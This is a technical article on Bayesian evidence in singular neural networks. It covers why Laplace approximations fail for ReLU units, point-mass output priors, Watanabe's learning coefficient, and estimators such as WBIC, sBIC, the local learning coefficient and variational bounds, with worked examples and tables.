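In a linear model, the parameters that fit the data equally well form a flat plane or line, and a Gaussian can follow it. In a network this set usually bends. The smallest example is a single ReLU unit without a bias,

f(x) = a · max(0, wx),

with one data point at x = 1 and independent standard normal priors on a and w. The output is aw if w is positive and zero otherwise. J is (w, a) in the first case, with the derivative for a listed first, and (0, 0) in the second.

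This example has an evidence that is easy to compute exactly. For a fixed positive w, the output is Gaussian with variance w², and the noise adds σ². Write g(y; v) for the density at y of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. Then

p(y) = ½ g(y; σ²) + ∫₀^∞ g(w; 1) g(y; w² + σ²) dw.

The first term comes from the half of the prior where the unit is off.

For y = 1 and σ = 0.01, the exact evidence is 0.0670. The parameters that fit the data lie on the curve aw = 1 with w positive, and the posterior peaks very close to (1, 1), where J is (1, 1) and the null direction is (1, −1). Laplace's formula gives 0.104 with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is 55% too high, and 0.073 with the full Hessian, which is 10% too high.

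The Gauss–Newton error arises because the Gaussian extends along the straight null direction while the curve bends away from it. One standard deviation along that direction, the true output has fallen from 1 to 0.5, which is fifty noise standard deviations from the data. The prior also falls off faster along the curve than along the straight line, with a curvature of 2 instead of 1 at the peak. The Gauss–Newton matrix omits this difference, which the full Hessian includes. Neither error disappears as the noise shrinks, because both concern the posterior's width along the curve, which the noise does not control.

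Laplace's formula does much worse at y = 0. The posterior then peaks at the origin, where J is (0, 0), so the only curvature comes from the prior and the formula applies no penalty. At σ = 0.01 it gives 39.9, while the exact evidence is 20.8. Without the ReLU, when f(x) = awx, Laplace's formula still gives 39.9 but the exact evidence is only 1.7. The squared error is a²w², which has no second-order terms at the origin, so every parameter setting fits perfectly under the quadratic expansion.

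Two papers describe the same problem in larger networks. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) points out that the Gauss–Newton matrix is degenerate as a measure of distance between parameters, and that Laplace's Gaussian can give different probabilities to parameters that represent the same function. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) reports that the standard approximation gives useful predictions only with a linearised network and a carefully tuned prior, and suggests that the Gaussian fits the posterior poorly. Linearising the one-unit network at (1, 1) replaces its output with a + w − 1, which, unlike the network's own output, is constant along the null direction. The 0.104 above is the exact evidence of that linear model, while the network's evidence is 0.0670.

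### The distribution of the outputs

The evidence can also be written as an integral over the N outputs, whose distribution under the parameter prior is called the *output prior*. If the output prior has a density p_out, the evidence is the average of p_out over a Gaussian of width σ centred on the data y. As σ shrinks to zero, the evidence tends to p_out(y) if p_out is continuous at y.

Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, derive the output prior from the *coarea formula*, which splits an integral over parameters into integrals over the sets of parameters that share an output. For a network with more parameters than outputs,

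p_out(z) = ∫ over {θ : f(θ) = z} of p(θ) / √det(JJᵀ) dS,

where dS measures volume within the set, which has dimension d − N. The determinant converts parameter volume into output volume. With one output, √det(JJᵀ) is the length of the gradient. Where the gradient is long, a small change of the parameters moves the output a long way, so only a thin layer of parameters gives outputs between z and z + dz.

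The formula can be checked on a linear model whose Jacobian J has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with a standard normal prior on its three parameters. The parameters for which both outputs are zero form a line through the origin. Integrating the prior density along this line gives 1/(2π), and det(JJᵀ) is 3, so the formula gives 1/(2π√3) ≈ 0.092. The model's output prior is a zero-mean Gaussian with covariance JJᵀ, and its density at zero has the same value.

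Column-rank deficiency causes no divergence here, because the formula integrates along the d − N null directions and they never enter the determinant. Row-rank deficiency makes the formula divide by zero, because det(JJᵀ) is then zero. Hodgkinson and colleagues, who build a model-selection criterion on p_out, therefore assume that J has full row rank at every parameter setting that fits the data and that p(θ)/√det(JJᵀ) has a finite integral over the parameter space. They say that JJᵀ often has full rank in practice. If J lacks full row rank on a region with positive prior probability, the second assumption fails.

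The parameters in such a region can produce only a zero-volume set of outputs. If the region has prior probability q, the output prior places probability q on that set, and no ordinary density can represent this part. *Sub-Riemannian interpolation inequalities* (2017) proves that, when there are as many parameters as outputs, the output distribution has a density if and only if the Jacobian determinant is nonzero almost everywhere.

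### One ReLU unit as the noise shrinks

In the one-unit network, the coarea formula applies to the half of the prior where w is positive. There √det(JJᵀ) is √(a² + w²). The parameters with output z form the curve a = z/w, and a step dw along it has length √(a² + w²) dw/w. The square roots cancel, which leaves

p_out(z) = (1/2π) ∫₀^∞ exp( −(w² + z²/w²)/2 ) dw/w = K₀(|z|)/2π.

K₀ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. It falls off slightly faster than e^(−|z|) for large z and grows like −log |z| near zero. The K₀ part of the output prior has total probability ½. The other half is a point mass at z = 0, because the output is zero whenever w is negative.

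The exact evidence therefore depends on the noise in very different ways at y = 0 and y = 1.

| σ | Evidence at y = 0 | Evidence at y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.232 |
| 0.1 | 2.48 | 0.0678 |
| 0.01 | 20.8 | 0.0670 |
| 0.001 | 200.7 | 0.0670 |

As σ → 0, the evidence at y = 1 converges to K₀(1)/(2π), about 0.067. At y = 0 it grows like 0.2/σ, because half of the prior mass fits the data perfectly. Its limit there is infinite, although every entry is finite.

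This growth affects model comparison even when the noise is nonzero. At y = 0, the evidence for the ReLU unit is 12 times that for the linear unit f(x) = awx if σ = 0.01, and 82 times if σ = 0.001. The ratio gives valid posterior odds at each nonzero noise level, but it is infinite if the comparison assumes no noise.

The divergence occurs only when the measurement is exactly zero. For y = 0.01, the region where the unit is off contributes at most 12.1 to the evidence. This maximum occurs at σ = 0.01, and the contribution tends to zero as σ decreases further towards zero.

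### How fast the evidence grows in general

Consider a region of parameter space where J has rank r, and suppose that some parameters in it reproduce the data exactly. The region's outputs spread over a surface of dimension r in the N-dimensional space of outputs. The likelihood has height (2πσ²)^(−N/2) and covers an area of about (2πσ²)^(r/2) on that surface. If the prior spreads the region's outputs over the surface with density ρ near the data, the region adds about

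ρ · (2πσ²)^(−(N−r)/2)

to the evidence. This grows like σ^(−(N−r)) as the noise shrinks, and tends to a constant if r = N.

The network f(x) = b·max(0, ax + c) + e from the previous section, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, shows the range of possible behaviour. Where its Jacobian J has rank below 3, the outputs lie on a line or on one of three planes.

| Measurements at inputs 0, 1 and 2 | Lowest-rank region that fits them | Evidence as σ → 0 |
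|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | unit off for all inputs, rank 1 | grows like 1/σ² |
| 1, 2, 3 | unit on for all inputs, rank 2 | grows like 1/σ |
| 0, 1, 3 | unit on for inputs 1 and 2, rank 3 | tends to a positive constant |
| 0, 1, 0 | none | tends to zero |

Ordinary regression behaves the same way. A straight line has two parameters, so if N points happen to lie exactly on a line, the model's evidence grows like σ^(−(N−2)). ReLU networks are unusual in that this can happen when there are more parameters than outputs.

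A region with little prior mass can still dominate the evidence. Suppose that a region with prior probability q gives zero for all N outputs, the rest of the prior spreads the outputs independently with standard deviation s, and all the measurements are zero. The region then dominates once σ/s falls below q^(1/N). In the two-layer example from the previous section, with ten units per layer, q is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With one output, σ/s would have to fall below q itself. With 100 outputs, q^(1/N) is 0.5, so the region would dominate once the noise σ was below half of s. Real targets are rarely all zero, and this does more than the small size of q to keep the region from dominating.

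An output prior spread over surfaces of different dimensions has a density in a more general sense. *ωPAP Spaces* (2023) proves this for every probabilistic program built from piecewise-analytic operations, a class that includes ReLU networks with Gaussian weights. The density is defined relative to a sum of measures, one for each dimension, which count points, measure length along curves, area on surfaces, and so on. For the single ReLU unit, the density is ½ at zero and K₀(|z|)/(2π) elsewhere. Two such densities can be compared only if they are defined relative to the same measure, so the theorem's method for computing a ratio includes a check of where each distribution puts its mass.

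### Priors on the noise and improper priors

The bound on the evidence assumed a fixed σ. If σ has a prior, the evidence also averages over noise levels, and the bound (2πσ²)^(−N/2) grows without limit as σ approaches zero. If the prior density of σ is positive near zero, as it is for a half-normal prior, the one-unit network's evidence at y = 0 is infinite because the integral of 0.2/σ down to zero diverges.

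Numerical integration can easily miss this divergence. With a standard half-normal prior on σ, each tenfold reduction in the lower limit of the integral adds only 0.37 to its value, so stopping at σ = 10⁻⁶ gives an unremarkable finite number. Choosing σ by maximising the evidence fails more visibly, because at y = 0 it selects σ = 0.

If the prior density of σ behaves like σᵏ near zero, a region of rank r that fits the data exactly contributes a finite amount to the evidence only if k is greater than N − r − 1. An inverse-gamma prior on the noise variance meets this condition for every N and r, because its density vanishes faster than any power of σ as σ approaches zero.

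Improper priors are a separate cause of infinite evidence. With a flat prior on a and w, the parameters that turn the unit off fill half of an infinite plane, and the likelihood has the same positive value throughout that half, so the evidence is infinite for every y and every noise level σ. A model with full column rank may have a finite integral under a flat prior, but its value depends on the prior's arbitrary constant. The normaliser of normalised maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, can also be infinite with the noise fixed.

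### Rank loss on a set of zero probability

Where the unit is on, J = (w, a) loses rank only at the origin, which has zero prior probability. The rank loss still affects the output prior, because K₀(|z|) is infinite at z = 0, but this singularity is logarithmic and has a finite integral. At y = 0, the region where the unit is on contributes about (1/2π) log(1/σ) plus a constant to the evidence. At σ = 0.01, this is 0.85 out of a total of 20.8. The contribution stays finite when integrated over σ, even if the prior on σ is positive near zero.

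The same holds for smooth networks. *Interpolation between Banach spaces and continuity of Radon-like integral transforms* (2013) shows that an analytic map on a ball whose derivative has full rank almost everywhere turns a smooth density on its inputs into a density on its outputs. A tanh network whose Jacobian has full row rank at almost all parameter settings therefore has an output prior with no point masses or other singular parts, although its density can be infinite at some outputs.

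How sharp the peaks are depends on the type of singularity. Glazer, Hendel and Sodin (2022), in *Integrability of pushforward measures by analytic maps*, measure this by how large ε can be before the integral of the output density raised to the power 1 + ε diverges. For a single output, they express this limit through the *log-canonical threshold* t, the value of s below which 1/|f(θ) − z|ˢ has a finite integral near the parameters in question. The threshold is closely related to the learning coefficient. If t ≥ 1, the integral of the density's power is finite for every ε. If t < 1, it is finite for ε below t/(1 − t).

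For f = aw at the origin the threshold is 1, which agrees with the logarithmic peak. If a network multiplies its input by the same weight m times, so that f = wᵐ, the threshold is 1/m. The output density then grows like |z|^(−(1−1/m)) near zero, and the evidence at y = 0 grows like σ^(−(1−1/m)). For m = 3 the evidence grows like σ^(−2/3), which is slower than the 1/σ growth that a dead region causes.

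Their results apply to maps that send every open set of parameters to a set containing an open set of outputs. A dead region violates this condition because the map sends an open set of parameters there to a single point.

Glazer and colleagues also show that summing independent copies smooths the peak. For a threshold of 1, at most two copies are needed for a bounded density. The sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ has density ½e^(−|z|), which is finite everywhere, so a network with two active units does not have the logarithmic peak.

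### Point masses in deep ReLU networks

*Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) derives the output prior of fully connected ReLU networks of any depth and width, for one nonzero input, Gaussian weights and no biases. The prior is a mixture of a point mass at zero and the output priors of linear networks whose widths are the possible numbers of active units in each layer.

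The size of the point mass follows from symmetry. As long as the previous layer's output is not zero, each unit in a layer receives a Gaussian sum with mean zero, so it is off with probability ½, independently of the other units in its layer. A layer of n units is entirely off with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the network's output is then zero. For hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on, the probability of an output of exactly zero is therefore

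1 − (1 − 2^(−n₁)) (1 − 2^(−n₂)) ⋯ .

The point mass is ½ for one hidden unit, as in the worked example, and ¼ for two hidden units in one layer. With two units and standard normal weights, the rest of the output prior has density K₀(|z|)/2π + e^(−|z|)/8. The first term comes from networks with one active unit and the second from networks with two.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Probability that the output is exactly zero |
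|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 27.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.3% |

The point mass grows with depth and shrinks exponentially with width. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) independently derives the same mixture and point mass by conditioning on one layer at a time. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan also drew 10⁸ samples for a range of depths and widths, and the histograms matched their formulas.

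As the widths grow, the output prior tends to a Gaussian, and several authors have calculated corrections to it in powers of 1/n. These corrections cannot reproduce the point mass, because 2⁻ⁿ shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that they also miss the heavy tails of the exact prior. In a network with L layers of weights, the probability of an output larger than ρ falls off roughly like exp(−ρ^(2/L)), so large outputs are much more probable in deep, narrow networks than in the Gaussian limit.

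For one measurement of exactly zero and one hidden layer of n units, the point mass dominates the evidence when σ is below roughly 2⁻ⁿ times the typical output size. For n = 30, this threshold is about a billionth of the typical output size.

These formulas cover a single input. With several inputs, a unit contributes nothing to any output only if it is off for all of them. For two inputs at an angle φ, a first-layer unit without a bias is off for both with probability (π − φ)/2π, which is ¼ for inputs at right angles and zero for opposite inputs. The chance that all the outputs are zero therefore falls quickly as the data spread out, but individual outputs can still be zero. In a network with one hidden layer of ten units and 1000 nonzero inputs, the expected number of inputs that switch off every unit is 1000/1024, or about one. Each such input gives J a row of zeros.

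Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the same exact prior to estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. They state the prior's point mass but keep only its continuous part, which they describe as a prior for networks that never output the zero vector. They rewrite this part as a mixture of Gaussians with random variances, so the evidence becomes a one-dimensional integral, like the one for a single unit.

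Leaving out the point mass and rescaling the continuous part to a total probability of one changes the evidence only moderately when the noise standard deviation σ is 1. For a single unit at y = 0, the evidence falls from its exact value of 0.357 to 0.315. At σ = 0.01, it falls from 20.8 to 1.7.

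## First remedy: replace the parameter count by the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, keeps the evidence but drops the Gaussian approximation to it. On this view, the evidence already penalises a singular model's complexity correctly, and only the penalty in BIC needs correcting. Murfet and colleagues argue that the correct large-sample score has the same form as BIC but replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which can be far smaller than d/2 in a deep network. They regard 2λ as the only geometrically meaningful count of a network's effective parameters, although it need not be a whole number.

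### The volume of nearly optimal parameters

Take the loss on a data point to be minus its log-likelihood, and let L(θ) be the average loss over the distribution that generates the data. Let θ₀ be a parameter setting with the lowest average loss, and write K(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ₀) for the excess at θ. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(θ) is below ε. Watanabe showed that if K is analytic, then as ε shrinks to zero

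V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number m is its *multiplicity*.

In a regular model, K is quadratic near its minimum. The parameters with K below ε fill an ellipsoid whose d axes have lengths proportional to √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, as in BIC. If K is quadratic in only d′ directions and constant in the others, λ = d′/2. The model f(x) = (θ₁ + θ₂)x therefore has λ = ½, because only the sum of its two slopes affects K.

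Where K rises more slowly than a quadratic, λ is smaller still. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the example K = a²b⁴, which has λ = ¼ at the origin although neither parameter is redundant there. They also interpret λ in terms of information. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies V(ε) by 2^(−λ), so specifying a parameter setting with half the excess loss takes λ more bits.

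A smooth, invertible change of parameters multiplies volumes by factors between two positive bounds, so it can change c but not the learning coefficient λ or m. Unlike d/2, λ depends on the true distribution. If the model can reproduce that distribution exactly, λ is at most d/2, because K grows at most quadratically around a perfect fit and V(ε) is therefore at least a constant times ε^(d/2).

### From the volume to the evidence

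The evidence equals the likelihood at θ₀ multiplied by the prior average of exp(−n × excess loss on the data). Replace the excess on the data by its expected value K for the moment. Integration by parts then turns the average over parameters into an integral over V:

∫ exp(−nK(θ)) p(θ) dθ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) V(s/n) ds.

Because e^(−s) is tiny unless s is moderate, the integral depends on V(ε) only for ε near 1/n. The evidence is roughly the best likelihood times the prior probability of parameters whose excess loss is below 1/n. Substituting the volume law gives c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) for large n, where Γ is the gamma function. Taking logarithms gives

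−log p(y) = n L_n(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms,

where L_n is the average loss on the n data points. The constant c, the prior density and the curvature all go into the bounded terms.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose K = a²b² and the prior is uniform on the unit square. K is below ε when ab is below √ε, and the area of that region is

V(ε) = √ε + ∫ from √ε to 1 of (√ε/a) da = √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

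So λ = ½, m = 2 and c = ½. Since Γ(3/2) = √π/2, the integral of exp(−na²b²) over the square behaves like

(√π/4) · n^(−1/2) · log n,

whereas BIC implies n^(−1). The next table gives minus the logarithm of the integral at two sample sizes, with the approximations to it. The WBIC column anticipates a method described below, and uses K in place of the loss on a random sample.

| n | Exact | λ log n − log log n − log(√π/4) | WBIC | BIC |
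|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.09 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96 | 5.10 | 5.86 | 13.82 |

At a million data points, BIC understates the integral by a factor of about 7,000. Watanabe's expansion understates it by 12%, and its error shrinks only like 1/log n.

### How resolution of singularities gives λ

In this example K is a single product of powers, which makes the integral easy. Most loss functions do not have this form, but Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of coordinates can produce it. The theorem, *resolution of singularities*, covers the nearly optimal parameters with finitely many patches. On each patch there are new coordinates u₁ to u_d in which

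K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) and prior density × volume factor = b(u) · u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d),

where b is positive and the exponents are whole numbers. The volume factor is the determinant of the change of coordinates.

With one coordinate, substituting t = nu^(2k) shows that the integral of exp(−nu^(2k)) u^h shrinks like n^(−(h+1)/(2k)). With several coordinates, the slowest of their rates sets the power of n. On each patch, λ is therefore the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it, since each of these after the first adds a factor of log n. For the whole model, λ is the smallest value over all patches, and m is the largest value among the patches that attain that λ.

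For example, substituting a = u and b = uv into the regular loss K = a² + b² gives K = u²(1 + v²), with volume factor u. The positive factor 1 + v² can be absorbed into u, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2.

For K = (b² − a³)², the best parameters form a curve with a sharp tip at the origin. Along the smooth part of the curve, λ is ½. Near the tip, the region where K is below ε has width proportional to ε^(1/6) in a and ε^(1/4) in b, so its area shrinks in proportion to ε^(5/12). Since 5/12 is less than ½, the tip sets the learning coefficient at 5/12, even though it is a single point with zero prior probability.

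Bhattacharya and colleagues analyse a network with two hidden units, four parameters and activation eˣ − 1, when the true function is zero. In suitable coordinates, K is u₁²u₂²u₄⁴ times a positive factor, and the volume factor near the point that determines λ is proportional to u₁u₂u₄². The ratios for u₁, u₂ and u₄ are 1, 1 and ¾, and λ is the smallest of these, ¾, compared with d/2 = 2.

Resolution also controls the randomness that the derivation above ignored. In the new coordinates, n times the excess loss on the data is nu^(2k) − √n u^k W_n(u), where W_n is a random function whose size stays bounded as n grows. With t = nu^(2k), this becomes t − √t W_n. Since n now appears only through W_n, the noise changes the bounded terms and leaves λ and m unchanged.

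The theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist, but finding them for a particular network is hard. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) separates the regular directions from the singular ones, which reduces the work for a fine-tuning method that adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives exact formulas for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no activation function. For networks with 10 units in every layer and no biases, the formulas give the following values.

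| Rank of the true matrix | Two weight matrices (200 parameters) | Four weight matrices (400 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ = 37.5, m = 1 | λ = 31.5, m = 5 |
| 5 | λ = 47, m = 2 | λ = 45.5, m = 4 |
| 10 | λ = 50, m = 1 | λ = 50, m = 1 |

BIC would use 100 in place of λ for the shallower network and 200 for the deeper one. Both networks compute a 10-by-10 matrix with 100 entries, so λ is 50, half the number of entries, when the true matrix has full rank. λ is smaller when the true matrix has lower rank, and extra depth then reduces it further.

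### WBIC: one sampling run at a chosen temperature

The formula for λ requires the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), published in 2013, estimates the log evidence without it. It uses a tempered posterior, with density proportional to p(y | θ)^β p(θ), where β is an inverse temperature. Setting β = 0 gives the prior, and β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior.

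Let F(β) be −log ∫ p(y | θ)^β p(θ) dθ. Then F(0) is zero and F(1) is minus the log evidence. The derivative of F at β is the average of nL_n(θ) over the tempered posterior. One way to compute F(1) is to sample at many values of β and integrate the derivative from 0 to 1. Sampling at a single, correctly chosen value would also be enough, because the derivative falls continuously as β rises and so equals its average over this interval, which is F(1), at some β between 0 and 1.

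Watanabe's expansion shows where that value lies. For large n, F(β) is about βnL_n(θ₀) + λ log(βn), so its derivative is about nL_n(θ₀) + λ/β. This matches the leading terms of F(1) if β = 1/log n. The procedure is then:

1. Set β = 1/log n.
2. Draw parameters from the tempered posterior with a Markov chain sampler.
3. Average nL_n(θ) over the draws, and use the result as an estimate of minus the log evidence.

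This remedy requires one sampling run over the whole parameter space. A conventional sampler needs the gradient on the full dataset at every step, and it must move between all the regions with posterior mass, which is difficult in a large network.

WBIC leaves out the (m − 1) log log n term, so it tends to understate the evidence when m exceeds 1. In the table for a²b², even with perfect sampling, WBIC is 0.9 above the exact negative log evidence at a million data points, which makes the evidence too small by a factor of 2.4. WBIC also has a random error of order √(λ log n / 2), according to the expansion in Lau and colleagues. With λ = 50 and a million data points, this error is about 19, compared with a λ log n penalty of 691. Two models whose log evidences differ by less than about 19 are then hard to rank with WBIC.

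### Singular BIC: averaging over possible truths

Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer's singular BIC (sBIC), from 2017, uses known learning coefficients and needs no sampling. However, λ depends on the distribution that generated the data. A model with three hidden units has a different coefficient if the data come from a network with one hidden unit than if they come from a network with three. Drton and Plummer therefore average over these possibilities.

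Arrange the models so that each contains the smaller ones. For model i, and for a truth that lies in its submodel j, compute

ℓᵢⱼ = (best-fit likelihood of model i) · n^(−λᵢⱼ) · (log n)^(mᵢⱼ−1).

The score Sᵢ is the average of ℓᵢⱼ over all submodels j up to and including i, weighted by Sⱼ. Since Sᵢ is itself one of the weights, this gives a quadratic equation in Sᵢ with one positive solution. The calculation starts with the smallest model and works upwards, and sBIC is the logarithm of Sᵢ.

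For example, suppose the smaller model contains only the zero function, and the larger one contains the functions θ₁ tanh(θ₂x). The larger model has λ = ½ and m = 2 if the true function is zero, and λ = 1 and m = 1 otherwise. The sBIC and BIC scores below are relative to the smaller model, at n = 1000. If the larger model improves the log-likelihood by only 0.5, its sBIC is −1.27 and its BIC is −6.41. If the improvement is 20, there is little doubt that the function is nonzero, and both scores are 13.09.

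The calculation takes almost no computing time, but it requires λ and m for every pair of model and submodel, and these values are known for few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer, which match the known values when there is one input. Using a bound instead of the exact value can make the penalty too large.

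### The local learning coefficient

WBIC and sBIC score a whole model. Lau and colleagues instead define a coefficient for one trained network by measuring V(ε) only inside a small ball around its parameters θ*. This local learning coefficient describes the part of the evidence that comes from the neighbourhood of θ*. Its estimator is WBIC restricted to that neighbourhood, minus the loss at θ*, divided by log n:

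λ̂ = (n / log n) · [ average of L_n(θ) near θ* − L_n(θ*) ].

If small random changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, λ̂ is small. Lau and colleagues draw the random changes with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that resembles ordinary training with added noise. The sampler starts at θ*, and each step has the form

Δθ = (η/2) · [ βn · g(θ) + γ(θ* − θ) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

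where g is the gradient of the average log-likelihood on a small random batch of data, η is the step size and β is 1/log n. The term with γ pulls the parameters back towards θ* and replaces the boundary of the ball. The algorithm records the batch loss at each step, discards the early steps, and averages the rest. Each step costs about as much as one step of training.

Lau and colleagues tested their estimates against the exact coefficients for deep linear networks. The two agreed closely in networks with up to 100 million parameters, whether θ* was an exact minimum or one found by training. They also applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. Nobody knows the true coefficients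 for ResNet18, so these estimates can only support comparisons between similar networks.

Several effects can bias λ̂ downwards. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the pull towards θ* reduces the contribution to λ̂ from ½ to ½ · βnh/(βnh + γ). With 50,000 data points and γ = 100, a direction with h = 0.02 contributes about half of what it should. If training stopped above the nearest minimum, the sampler can reach points with loss below L_n(θ*), which lowers λ̂ and can make it negative. A multiplicity above 1 also lowers the estimate. For K = a²b², where λ is 0.5, perfect sampling with no pull gives 0.36 at a thousand data points and 0.42 at a million.

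Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the coefficient with the Gaussian pull equals the one defined by the ball. They note that Watanabe's conditions hold automatically if the model can reproduce the true distribution, but that it is unclear how reasonable the conditions are for real data.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes λ exactly for polynomials in two variables, which lets researchers check a sampler on more varied singularities than those of linear networks. Kurumadani's upper bounds provide a more limited check, since an estimate well above the bound must be wrong but one below it is not necessarily right.

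A complex function can also have a low learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = ½, while the lookup table has λ = 1/16 because the loss is very flat around w = 0. The evidence therefore favours the lookup table when both fit equally well. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

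### Variational bounds

Variational inference replaces sampling by optimisation. For any distribution q over the parameters,

log p(y) ≥ (average of log p(y | θ) under q) − KL(q ‖ prior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from the prior. Maximising the right-hand side over a family of distributions gives a lower bound on the log evidence. The *mean-field* family treats all parameters as independent.

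For K = a²b², a mean-field distribution can confine a to values of about s and b to values of about t. The average loss is then proportional to ns²t², and the divergence from the uniform prior is about log(1/s) + log(1/t). Both depend only on the product st, and their sum is smallest when st ≈ 1/√n. The bound is therefore −½ log n plus a constant, which has the right learning coefficient. It lacks the log log n term because the true posterior covers every way of dividing the product between a and b, while a mean-field distribution covers only one.

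Bhattacharya and colleagues prove in general that, if K is already a product of powers and the randomness of the data is ignored, the best mean-field bound is −λ log n plus a bounded term. They also ran the usual coordinate-by-coordinate optimisation on examples with two parameters. With λ = 1 and m = 2, the fitted coefficient of log n was −1.000 and that of log log n was 0.0025, whereas the coefficient of log log n in the exact evidence is 1.

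These results hold in the coordinates that resolution provides, which are rarely available for a network. In the original coordinates, a variational family can have a leading coefficient larger than λ, and the gap between the bound and the log evidence then grows in proportion to log n. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, try to learn suitable coordinates during the optimisation. They pass a generalised gamma base distribution through a trainable, invertible map. In each coordinate, the base density is proportional to u^h exp(−βu^(2k)), the same form as a resolved posterior. In their experiments, this base gave better evidence bounds than a Gaussian base.

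Computing the bound requires training the map and q. Apart from noise in estimating the averages, the bound never exceeds the evidence. The gap between them is generally unknown, so a difference between two models' bounds may reflect how well q fits each posterior.

### What changes for ReLU networks

Watanabe's theorems assume that the log-likelihood ratio is an analytic function of the parameters, which it is not in a ReLU network. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) state in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* that the conventional theory therefore cannot be applied to ReLU networks. This is a serious objection because the theory's advocates often use deep networks as their main example.

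If K is analytic and not zero everywhere, λ is positive because the zeros of K have no volume. If K is not analytic, λ can be zero. The one-unit network f(x) = a · max(0, wx) has λ = 0 if all the inputs are positive and the true function is zero, because the half of the prior with negative w fits perfectly. Its evidence therefore has no log n penalty. If the inputs have both signs, the unit is on for some of them whatever the sign of w, so K is proportional to a²w² on each side of w = 0, and again λ = ½ and m = 2.

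Part of the theory still holds when the inputs come from a fixed, finite list. Within each activation region, K is a polynomial, and polynomial equations define the boundaries between regions, so one can resolve singularities in each region separately and add the volumes. On a bounded parameter space, the network's learning coefficient is the smallest of the regions' coefficients. A region where every parameter fits perfectly has coefficient 0.

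Averaging over continuously distributed inputs makes K smoother than the network, but not analytic. Suppose the model is max(0, x − θ), the true value of θ is 0 and x is uniform between −1 and 1. The mean squared error is ½(θ² − ⅔θ³) for positive θ and ½(θ² − ⅓θ³) for negative θ. Its first two derivatives are continuous at zero, but the third jumps. The quadratic term still gives λ = ½, so the volume law holds here. However, Watanabe's control of the random function W_n requires the log-likelihood ratio to be analytic before averaging, and in this example it is not.

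Another option is to replace ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, log(1 + e^(sz))/s, which approaches ReLU as the sharpness s increases. The theorems then apply for every finite s, but their limit may describe only sample sizes far larger than those available in practice. For example, a unit with input −1 is dead under ReLU, but under softplus with s = 10 it outputs about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. With noise of variance 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, detecting this output takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ data points. Below that sample size, the evidence behaves as if the unit were dead, whatever the smooth network's λ.

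Nagayasu and Watanabe prove a bound for ReLU networks directly. Suppose that a smaller ReLU network generated the data, and that the model is at least as deep and as wide. If the inputs are bounded, minus the log evidence, averaged over datasets, is at most

nS + λ* log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the true distribution, C is a constant and λ* is half the number of parameters in the smaller network. The proof finds a large enough volume of good parameters. Surplus units can be dead for a whole range of weights, and extra layers can pass the signal through for a whole range of weights if the last layer compensates. Only the remaining parameters have to be accurate to within about √ε. Since ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, errors of that size raise K by no more than a multiple of ε.

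Suppose the true network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, with 61 parameters, and the model has three hidden layers of 100 units, with 21,401 parameters. The bound on the learning coefficient is 30.5, whereas BIC uses half the model's parameter count, 10,700.5. With a million data points, the penalties are about 421 and 148,000. If the inputs are unbounded, some surplus units in the first layer are active for some inputs however the weights are set, so their outgoing weights must be close to zero. This raises the bound by half the number of weights from those surplus units to the true network's units in the next layer.

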